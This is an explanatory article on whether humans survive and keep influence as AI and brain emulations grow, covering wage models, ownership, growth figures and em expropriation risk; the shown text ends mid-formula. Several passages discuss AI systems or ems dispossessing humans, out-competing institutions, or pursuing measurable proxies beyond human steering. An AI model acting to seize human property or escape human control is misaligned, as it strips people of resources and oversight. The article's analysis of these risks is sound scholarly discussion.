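# Whether humans can persist and stay relevant as digital systems grow

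## What it means for people to persist and stay relevant

Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued for decades about what would happen to people if software did most of the work. The dispute is about whether people would survive and how much say they would keep. It starts from a difference in how fast the populations of people and digital systems can grow, and it arises even if the machines are not hostile.

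An employer who wants twice as many human engineers must hire them away from other work or wait for a generation to grow up, while one who wants twice as many copies of an AI system must find twice the computing capacity. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. A digital mind could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no upbringing. Bostrom thought a population of such minds might double in days or less. That is probably too quick, since somebody has to build the hardware for each copy. But even if the population doubled every six months, one digital mind would become about a million in ten years, when a child born at the start would still be in primary school.

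Persistence is the continued survival of human beings, or of minds that count as their continuation. Relevance is people's ability to affect what economies, states and cultures do, through work, ownership, votes or choice. People can persist while losing relevance. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the head of a hammer factory would like to keep her staff, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper. Customers only want the cheapest hammer, so she must buy the robots too or close. If her former workers receive a good pension, they persist, perhaps in more comfort than before, but they lose the relevance they had through work, including the power to strike or to leave for a better job. They can still vote. Marginalisation is the loss of most human relevance across all these routes combined, whether or not people survive and prosper.

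The extreme case of the hammer factory is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. Even then, a person might have influence through an AI representative, an AI system that acts and negotiates for one person or group. How much relevance this preserves depends on the representative's alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system or institution does what the people concerned want.

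*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before or grow richer, but their share of influence falls. For example, a shop might stock what a shopper likes when she is one of a few hundred customers, but stop doing so once nearly all its trade is with machine-run firms. She has as much to spend on groceries as before, but has to take what is on the shelf. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or affect decisions that concern them. The shopper would reach that point if those firms bid up rent and electricity until she could no longer afford them.

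Kulveit and colleagues apply the same two terms outside the economy. In the milder state, human art could flourish as never before but remain a niche in a mostly machine-made culture, and elections could continue while AI systems draft and implement the laws. In the more severe state, culture could move beyond anything people understand or benefit from, and citizens could live under rules that none of them can follow without a machine's help. They consider even the milder state an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about living standards could reject it while accepting every prediction.

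### Who counts as people

An unaugmented person is a biological human who uses tools but whose mind has no technical enhancement. An augmented person thinks with the help of implants, biological changes or close coupling to software. An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom describes how one might be made. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a large enough computer would run the result. Nobody has done this with a human brain.

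The categories matter because their members reproduce differently. Augmented people may think faster, but they still have children at the biological pace. Emulations can be copied like any other file and can run at different speeds. So the same future can look like the near-disappearance of humanity or its greatest expansion, depending on whether one counts a billion copies of a few hundred scanned brains as people. Bostrom saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, and asked whether the minds were conscious and had a welfare that mattered. Others will want the biological species, or themselves, to go on. Anyone who claims that "humans" would keep their share of the future needs to specify which of these they mean.

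### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Let human income from every source (wages, rents, dividends, pensions) grow at a continuous rate h, and the whole economy at a rate g. After t years human income has multiplied by e^(ht) and the economy by e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives

human share after t years = starting share × e^(−(g−h)t)

Only the gap between the two rates matters. If human income stays constant (h = 0) and so does the population, the average person is equally well off every year.

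If people's incomes stay constant while the economy doubles every 15 years (about 4.7% growth a year), the human share of the economy halves every 15 years. It falls to a quarter of its starting value after 30 years, a sixteenth after 60 and about 1% after a century. If the economy doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year (2^12), and a human share that began at 100% ends the year at 0.024%. People who earned all of a $100 trillion economy would still earn $100 trillion, but out of $409,600 trillion.

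In both economies, the human share falls to 1% after 6.6 doublings, which takes a century in the slow one and less than seven months in the fast one. Ordinary growth in human income hardly helps in the fast case. If human income doubles every 15 years, the share at the end of the first year is 0.026% rather than 0.024%. To hold its share, human income would have to double every month as well. Wages are unlikely to grow that fast, but income from owning a fixed fraction of the growing economy could, and so could revenue from a tax that took a fixed fraction of it.

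For this reason the human share differs from the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work. Kulveit and colleagues note that the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. If people owned all the machines, the labour share could fall to zero while the human share stayed at 100%.

The claim that "nobody becomes poorer" assumes that prices do not rise. Demand for land and energy would be far higher in an economy 4,096 times as large, and if that raised their price, a constant income in dollars would buy less food and shelter. Bostrom points out that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, so if total income stayed constant while the population grew, the average person would become poorer. People whose share of income falls do not necessarily lose other kinds of power. Economic growth does not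 by itself reduce their share of votes, though that share would shrink if emulations could vote and copy themselves before polling day.

### How fast the digital side is growing

No economy has ever doubled in a month. The quantities growing fast today are narrower, and people call nearly all of them "exponential".

The best-known figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. In its January update, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is the most quoted but the least certain, because METR gave no error range for it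 and it had been 109 days under the previous set of tasks and models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The 131-day figure is close to the rounded four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

That article summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

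The measured pace of AI progress varies with the conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that were not allowed to write out their reasoning before answering. Their time horizon is roughly three minutes and has doubled about once a year since 2019. Inside OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That rate doubled in seven months, but it can double at most once more because it cannot exceed 100%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate the length of real tasks an AI can handle, and that the gap is widening.

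*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no true interval scale, meaning no unit like the degree Celsius that always stands for the same amount of improvement. The capability figures therefore can't show that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as able.

The physical size of digital systems can be measured in standard units. According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and about 485 in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the same 17% rise from the agency's November outlook, along with a projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The stock of accelerated servers, which run AI workloads, has grown 18-fold since 2020. The agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose inferred capacity rose tenfold in 24 months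 to 17 gigawatts. For comparison, data centres of all kinds have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, according to *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The table below compares the growth figures in the same terms. The yearly factors, and the doubling times in the three physical rows, are calculated from the reported growth.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
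|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, models since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold | METR |
| Task length, models since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold | METR |
| Task length, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | METR |
| Capacity of 93 tracked AI data centres | about 7 months | 3.2-fold | Asianet Newsable |
| Task length without written reasoning | about 1 year | 2-fold | *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons* |
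| Stock of accelerated servers | 14 to 17 months | 1.6- to 1.8-fold | Asianet Newsable |
| Electricity use of all data centres | about 4.4 years | 1.17-fold | Asianet Newsable |

The g in the share formula is growth in income, which none of these rates measures. Nobody knows how much income a longer time horizon brings, so it would be a mistake to put 89 days into the formula. The server stock comes closer, since a machine workforce needs machines. But better chips and software let each server do more work every year, so both servers and electricity understate the growth of machine labour. Growth in the physical series is also limited. The 93 tracked sites should reach about 50 gigawatts on completion, which leaves room for roughly one and a half more doublings. The agency expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to last for years.

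The rates may not stay constant either. METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Its main finding, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, with much uncertainty. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check this. If AI does speed up its own development and the economy follows, g would rise over time, and the human share would fall faster than the formula predicts with a fixed g.

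### How the question took shape

Bostrom's 2004 essay disputed the belief that evolution tends towards valuable outcomes. He described how competition among digital minds could remove consciousness or joy from the world, and he thought the only remedy might be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. The economist Robin Hanson, whose earlier work on the economics of uploading Bostrom had cited, wrote a book about a world of brain emulations, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which biological humans live on as retired owners. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then described a scenario without brain emulation. In his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), ordinary machine learning systems pursue what people can measure rather than what they want, until human reasoning can no longer steer the result. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the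 discussion from AI systems to whole societies. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence as people are replaced step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power by AI. By late 2026 the argument had also turned to intentions. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi asked how anyone who builds superintelligence could avoid handing power over to it, and whether to build it at all if nobody can.

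There are six competing views on whether people can persist and stay relevant. The most reassuring is that employers will still need human workers even when machines do most tasks better. Hanson's scenario supports a different hope, that people can live well on what they own without working. Advocates of enhancement think people can keep up by augmenting their minds or becoming emulations. In Bostrom's scenarios, however, competition might displace even enhanced and emulated people. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop serving people whose work, taxes and military service they no longer need. Others think that worrying about this gradual loss of relevance distracts from the real dangers, which are misaligned AI and a small group of people gaining control while most others lose it.

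## The view that people will still be needed as workers

Automation has spread for two centuries, and most people still have jobs that pay far better than those of their ancestors. Many economists expect this to continue even if machines come to outperform people at everything. Somebody who is better than you at every task can still gain by hiring you, because her own time is limited. The computing capacity that AI systems run on is limited too, so capacity used for fusion research can't also run a hotel's front desk. Customers also sometimes want a person to do the work, as when they pay to watch tennis.

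These are good reasons to think that people could find some kind of work. It is less clear how much the work would pay, or whether it would make a noticeable difference if they stopped doing it.

### Comparative advantage and the level of wages

The principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, holds that the better producer gains by hiring the worse one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour a robot can draft 100 contracts or cook 10 meals, while a cook can draft one contract or cook five meals. The robot is better at both, but its owner gives up ten contracts for each meal it cooks, while the cook gives up only a fifth of a contract. If they trade at four contracts a meal, both gain. The cook gets 20 contracts for an hour of cooking, instead of the one she could have drafted, and the owner gets five meals for 20 contracts instead of 50.

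However, the owner will never pay more for a meal than the robot time it saves is worth. If an hour of robot time rents for $20, the cook can charge up to $2 a meal and earn up to $10 an hour. If robots become so plentiful that an hour rents for 20 cents, she can earn at most 10 cents an hour, even though her comparative advantage is the same as before.

Ten cents an hour might be enough to live on if everything else became a hundred times cheaper as well. But the cook may not earn enough if her food depends on something robots can't make more of, such as land. If farms have to compete for land with solar panels and data centres, and the ingredients for a meal cost 50 cents as a result, she has to work five hours to buy them. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, that people always benefit from specialising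 and trading, but that the benefit can be too small to keep them fed.

Even the claim that people will have some job assumes that hiring a person costs an employer nothing beyond the wage. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of Epoch AI and Stanford. Patel suggested that firms would build production lines around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person on such a line might slow down or spoil the rest of the work. An employer might then refuse to hire that person even for free.

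### What a worker is worth once compute can replace her

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what scarce compute would mean for wages. For each kind of work he writes

X = L + Q/α

X is the total amount of the work done, L is the amount that people do, and Q is the compute that firms devote to it. α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Today α is infinite for many kinds of work, because no number of servers could do them. Restrepo defines AGI as the technology that makes α finite for all work. He includes physical work and work such as therapy, where he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

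He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, and if its amount stays fixed, its price rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of academic economists as examples.

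Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Suppose that only people repaired power lines. Machines would produce more of everything else each year while the number of human repairers stayed about the same, so each repair would become more valuable. Eventually a repair would be worth more than the compute needed to do it, and firms would use machines for the job. In his conference slides, Restrepo uses an example to explain why machines shouldn't leave such work to people, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that each should specialise. If machines bake ever more bread while people make a fixed amount of wine, the world ends up with plenty of bread and hardly any wine, so it would be better for machines to make some wine too.

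Once a machine can do the same repair, nobody will pay a person more than the machine would cost. The wage settles at

wage = A × α

where A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. Someone who can do several kinds of work will choose the one with the highest α, since that saves the most compute. People in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than this ceiling. If a hotel receptionist cost more than the compute needed to replace her, the hotel would replace her. She keeps her job because she is cheap.

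Suppose it takes four servers to replace one worker (α = 4), each server adds $15,000 of output a year (A), and each worker earns $60,000. In a small economy with 150 workers and 400 servers, the workers produce as much as 600 servers, so output is $15,000 × (400 + 600) = $15 million, and the labour share is 60%. The table shows how this economy changes as its compute doubles.

| Doublings of compute | Servers | Output | Wage | Labour share |
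|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $15 million | $60,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 800 | $21 million | $60,000 | 43% |
| 2 | 1,600 | $33 million | $60,000 | 27% |
| 3 | 3,200 | $57 million | $60,000 | 16% |
| 5 | 12,800 | $201 million | $60,000 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 409,600 | $6.2 billion | $60,000 | 0.15% |

The wage stays flat after AGI because total output is then the sum of what people and servers each produce. Before AGI, a better machine makes the person who runs it more productive, which raises her wage. Once machines can run themselves, an extra server doesn't make her more productive.

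Nobody's pay falls in this economy, but the workers lose nearly all their bargaining power. A strike by all 150 would cut output by 60% at the start, but by only 0.15% after ten doublings. This explains Restrepo's title. Today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in his AGI economy we would not be missed. For people who live on wages, this is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

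Better software can help or hurt the worker. If two servers instead of four can do her job and nothing else improves, her wage halves. If software becomes twice as efficient at every job, each server also produces twice as much, so A doubles and she still earns $60,000. Restrepo also considers an economy in which compute does the scientific research. New discoveries then make both people and servers more productive, and his equations imply that wages rise with the level of technology. The labour share still tends to zero, because output also grows with the number of servers.

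This limit could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. (*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10^18 for all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for one brain.) Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform nearly 10^26 operations a second, so the world's computing capacity would have to double about 16 times to match them. But α may have little to do with brain capacity, because an AI system might need far less compute than a brain for bookkeeping and far more for plumbing.

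### Better off than when?

Restrepo also argues that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked there as people did before, they would earn the old wage. But a competitive economy already employs its workers where they add the most, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding output worth at least the old wage before they moved.

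The argument is valid, but it is less reassuring for today's workers than it appears. An average can rise while people whose skills are cheap to replace lose heavily. Restrepo also concedes that the argument fails if the people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for the land and energy they need. In addition, "before AGI" in his proof means an economy with no compute and no automated work. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that going from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. Much of workers' present pay depends on machines that need people to run them, and they could lose that part.

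*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how much people will still be needed as workers. It ranks all tasks by complexity. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain line, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Making anything takes a mix of all the tasks.

As machines become able to do more tasks, they raise wages by taking over work that had been held back by a shortage of workers, but they also lower wages by pushing displaced workers into the tasks that remain. In one of the paper's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%, and the fall is over by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the other 9%, but there are too many workers for so few tasks.

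Investment has the opposite effect. As it adds machines to the automated tasks, the tasks that only people can do become the scarce ones again. The path of wages therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise for ever, while output grows about 2% a year |
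| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks soon, then a long slow tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After the collapse, a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same amount of work, which is a bit over a third of the starting wage with the paper's parameter values. Meanwhile, output growth in the baseline AGI scenario settles at 18% a year.

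This is consistent with Restrepo's result, although the two seem to conflict. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. Workers end up no worse off than people who never had machines, as Restrepo's proof requires, but they lose everything that machines had added to their pay before full automation.

### Land, energy and subsistence

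In the model so far, only labour and capital are scarce. Korinek and Suh also add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, which receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where they would otherwise rise for ever. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital.

Barnett builds his case for wages below subsistence on the same idea. Output in his model is

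Y = T × L^a × K^b × W^c

where T is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AGIs together), K is capital and W is land. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. But nobody can double the land.

With the invented values a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, doubling both labour and capital raises output by 87% and lowers the wage by about 7%. After ten doublings, the wage has halved, and the rent on a hectare has risen 512-fold because it rises in step with output. Someone who lives on her wages and has to rent the land that grows her food could no longer afford to eat.

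Better technology can make up for the scarcity of land. In this example, technology has to improve by about 7% with every doubling to hold the wage steady, and food would still become more expensive unless farmers also learned to grow it on less land. Barnett thinks technology could make up for the scarcity for many years, since AGIs would also do research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker and machine by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

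For most of history, scarce land kept wages near subsistence. If wages fell too far below that level, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would remove this floor on wages. A machine needs only energy and upkeep, so the number of machines could keep growing even at wages too low to feed people.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers are his own judgement, not results from the model, and they allow for regulation that protects human workers and for customers who prefer people. They concern only wages. He expects most people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) repeat this claim in *Life after work*, published on the website of Mechanize, a company with an interest in automating work.

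Restrepo responds to the land problem by arguing that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if wages fell, though this would be of little help to a tenant who depends on wages.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about resources and research. If production in Restrepo's model requires land in fixed supply, wages are no longer guaranteed to rise. If machines in Korinek and Suh's model can do research, wages recover from the collapse and then grow explosively along with output. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter, with fast progress first and scarce resources later, but they don't model them together. Barnett's long-run argument is persuasive if machines keep multiplying and technology has limits. His 20-year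 figure is much weaker because it depends on whether land or research matters more in the first decades, which nobody has estimated.

### Work that people want a person to do

Restrepo's ceiling on wages exists because α, the amount of compute needed to replace a person's work, is finite. For some work, α may be infinite. A machine might imitate a singer perfectly, but no amount of compute can replace her if the audience came to hear her in particular.

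Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, defines the relational sector as goods and services that are worth more because a person provided them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy and much of hospitality. A doctor's work might count even if machines did all of it except talking to the patient. Imas opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

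Imas draws on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects people to do the same with whatever AI makes cheap, and to spend more on one another's services. Rich households already tend to spend more on such services. The top fifth of American households spends 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. He accepts that the labour share may fall, but not that it would go to zero.

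Imas also has experimental evidence. In a study he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger claim than the essay's figures support. A taste for unique prints is also weak evidence of how much of their income people would spend on human services if they were ten times richer. Imas says that economists lack the data to predict this, and that he is describing a scenario.

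Trammell's central prediction is that the share of spending on such work will stay small. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, because people kept inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian centuries ago might have expected people to soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. If machines keep producing new kinds of goods, people may never run out of other things to want.

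Patel raised a different problem, which is that only people want a human barista. Firms run by machines would buy mostly from one another, and that money would never reach a human worker. If relational work were the only paid work left, then

labour share = human share of all income × fraction of it that people spend on human work

Suppose people receive 80% of all income and spend 30% of it on one another's work. The labour share is then 24%. If the human share of income falls to 1%, the labour share can't exceed 1%, even if people spend all their income on one another's work. The relational sector can therefore keep a large labour share only if people maintain their share of income in some other way, chiefly through ownership.

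Restrepo doubts that work with cultural value could be a bottleneck. It has to compete with machine-made entertainment, and tastes vary from place to place. He says that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor as a Colombian. Even an art form that everyone valued without limit would enrich only a few performers. Thompson and colleagues are more sympathetic, arguing that compute could hardly replace athletes because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. But they also show that an economy can grow without limit while people still do some of the tasks, so athletes could keep their jobs without becoming important to growth.

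Law or custom might also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough such jobs keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But these jobs may not stay reserved. If AI judges were shown to be less biased than human ones, it would be hard to justify having a human judge a defendant. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, since states that let AI run more of their politics would tend to outcompete the rest.

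### The path to the long run, and who has power on it

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues think this obscures what matters most. The performance that a dollar buys in microprocessors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have limits too, and if replacing people stays expensive, firms will go on hiring them. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision which found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That analysis covers only one technology, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose AI. Still, if compute stops growing early, the labour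 share will stop falling early too. In the table's invented economy, workers receive 27% of income if growth stops after two doublings.

Whether software or compute advances first also matters to workers. If software can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and software limits automation, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Restrepo shows that wages for a skill then drop suddenly when software can do the last task the skill was useful for, because workers have no other task to move to. In the meantime, people whose work is still hard to automate can earn a large premium. Lichtenberg sees a parallel in today's building trades, where workers on data-centre sites earn about 32% more than those on other sites.

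Workers in these models move to new tasks without a spell of unemployment or retraining, so the models can't show how many people would lose a career or how long they would go without one. Korinek and Suh's basic model also has a single representative household, which owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When wages collapse, this household grows richer because it collects the profits too.

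The economic models leave out political power. Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include any political economy. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues point out that the shareholders of AGI firms might have enough political power to change this. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that society would also have less reason to care about people once it no longer needed their labour.

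Korinek and Suh consider a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year AGI scenario, the government lets automation run freely until about year 14 and then slows it down. Wages then keep growing indefinitely, but the economy gives up a growing share of what it could have produced, eventually almost all of it. The owners of the idle machines would have a growing reason to get the limit lifted, and strikes would no longer give workers much leverage.

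## The view that people can live well as owners

A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a supermarket chain lives partly on the chain's profits without working there. If machines did all the work, everyone could in principle live this way. Wages could fall to almost nothing and people would still be comfortable, provided they owned enough of the machines and nobody took them away.

### Hanson's retired humans

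Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes this future most fully. In his scenario, firms scan a small number of exceptionally productive people and run trillions of copies, called ems. A typical em thinks roughly 1,000 times as fast as a person. The ems crowd into their own cities, while biological humans live far away and support themselves with the returns from their investments.

The ems earn barely enough to keep running. Suppose an em accountant costs $2,000 a year in hardware, electricity and cooling, and earns $10,000. People can profit by running more copies, until there are so many em accountants that their pay falls to about $2,000. Human accountants can't live on that, so they stop working. But the people who own the computers, power stations and land share in everything the ems produce beyond their running costs.

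How rich these owners become depends on growth, and Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes his reasons in a 2016 review for Econlib. One is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Another is that farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies far faster than farming ones. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

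Caplan doesn't believe the economy would double every month, which would turn $1,000 invested across it into $4.1 million in a year. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate, because zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow them down. If growth rose from 3% a year to 6%, the $1,000 would become $1,060 after a year, and only people who were already wealthy could retire on their investments.

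In an exchange that Caplan published on Econlib, Hanson replied that one could have made the same case against the jump from farming to industry. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks fast growth is impossible, but it does little to support a doubling time of one month in particular. Mines, chip factories and power lines would also have to double every month, and we can infer almost nothing about how long that takes from the speed of a printer.

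### Are rich owners marginalised?

Hanson calls these humans marginalised, as foragers and subsistence farmers are today. Caplan finds this bizarre, because nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. He adds that nobody feels sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars. Hanson replies that he borrowed the language of his audiences. Many people who heard his talks disliked the idea that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while.

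If marginalisation means losing most influence by every route, Caplan is right that people who own 90% of the wealth have not been marginalised. But he also supposes that they would be "ultimately in charge", which the speed of the ems makes doubtful. If a shareholder takes a day to read a proposal, the ems who run the company wait almost three years for her answer, and they live through a thousand years between annual meetings. She could still collect dividends and sell her shares, but she could hardly supervise anyone. In a comment under the review, Hanson asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms even now.

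### Would ems leave human property alone?

Hanson argues that ems might let humans keep their wealth, much as we let retired people keep theirs. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because some are our relatives and friends, and partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on. Ems would not expect to become human, but they would expect to retire, and retired ems would be as easy to rob as retired humans. If ems used the same banks and courts as people, they might be reluctant to set that precedent.

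Hanson calls this only "a reasonable hope". The age of em would last a year or two on the human calendar, and he says he can tell us little about what might happen after that.

For the ems, though, a year or two is a very long time. Caplan supposes that each em generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems experience millennia in one human year, he puts the chance at about 40% per human year. The calculation is

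chance of expropriation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance in each generation and n is the number of generations. With p at 0.5%, it takes about 102 generations to reach 40%. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, a human year contains only 40 generations, and the chance is 18%. To get Caplan's figure, ems would have to live through about 2,550 years in each human year, or have generations of less than ten years.

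Even the lower figure implies a high risk over a long retirement. On the same assumptions, the chance reaches 33% after two human years and 87% after ten. To keep it below 10% over a 30-year retirement, the risk in each em generation would have to be under about 1 in 11,000.

The formula also assumes that the chance is the same in every generation, whatever happened in earlier ones. The table relaxes that assumption in several ways. All the numbers are invented, and in every row the chance in the first generation is 0.5%.

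| How the risk behaves | Chance after 1 human year | Chance after 2 human years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% in every generation | 18% | 33% |
| Shrinks by a twentieth each generation | 8% | 9% |
| Grows by a twentieth each generation | 46% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 chance of a hostile em society with a 10% risk per generation, otherwise no risk | 5% | 5% |

Caplan expects the risk to grow. In a later summary for Econlib, he argues that within a few generations the ems would have their own identity and social circle, while a small human minority held most of the wealth and contributed nothing. The risk might instead shrink if each generation that respected human property made it more normal for the next to do so.

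The last row drops the assumption of independence. If em societies are either hostile or safe, and we don't know which kind we would get, then 40 peaceful generations are good evidence that we got the safe kind. The total risk never rises above 5%, however long the ems last. So how the risk changes over time matters far more than whether a human year contains 40 generations or 102.

Nobody has estimated p, and Caplan chose 0.5% to illustrate his argument. Hanson didn't dispute the calculation, but said Caplan had read him as more reassuring than he intended. Caplan himself doesn't predict a revolt, because he thinks employers would copy only humble, docile workaholics, in which case p could be close to zero.

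Hanson's argument from shared institutions might also work for AIs that are not copies of anybody. In *The case for AI property rights*, the essayist Guive Assadi describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. Each party respects other people's property because it expects everyone else to do the same, even if the parties feel no affection for each other and differ in strength. If AIs seized what people own, they would weaken the rules that protect their own property. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he therefore proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the property system.

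This view is most persuasive if AIs become obsolete too. An AI that newer models will overtake next year has good reason to defend the property of those who can no longer compete. The view is less persuasive if AIs can agree on an exception to property rights that covers only biological humans, who would be easy to single out. AIs might be able to dispossess people without breaking the law. For example, a land tax that only data centres could afford would force families out of their homes even though their title deeds remained valid.

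### What it takes to keep a share

Even if nobody takes anything from them, owners can lose their share of the world's wealth by earning too little on it or spending too much. Let r be the yearly return on an owner's wealth after tax, c the fraction of that wealth she spends each year, and g the growth rate of all wealth. Then

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + r − c) ÷ (1 + g)

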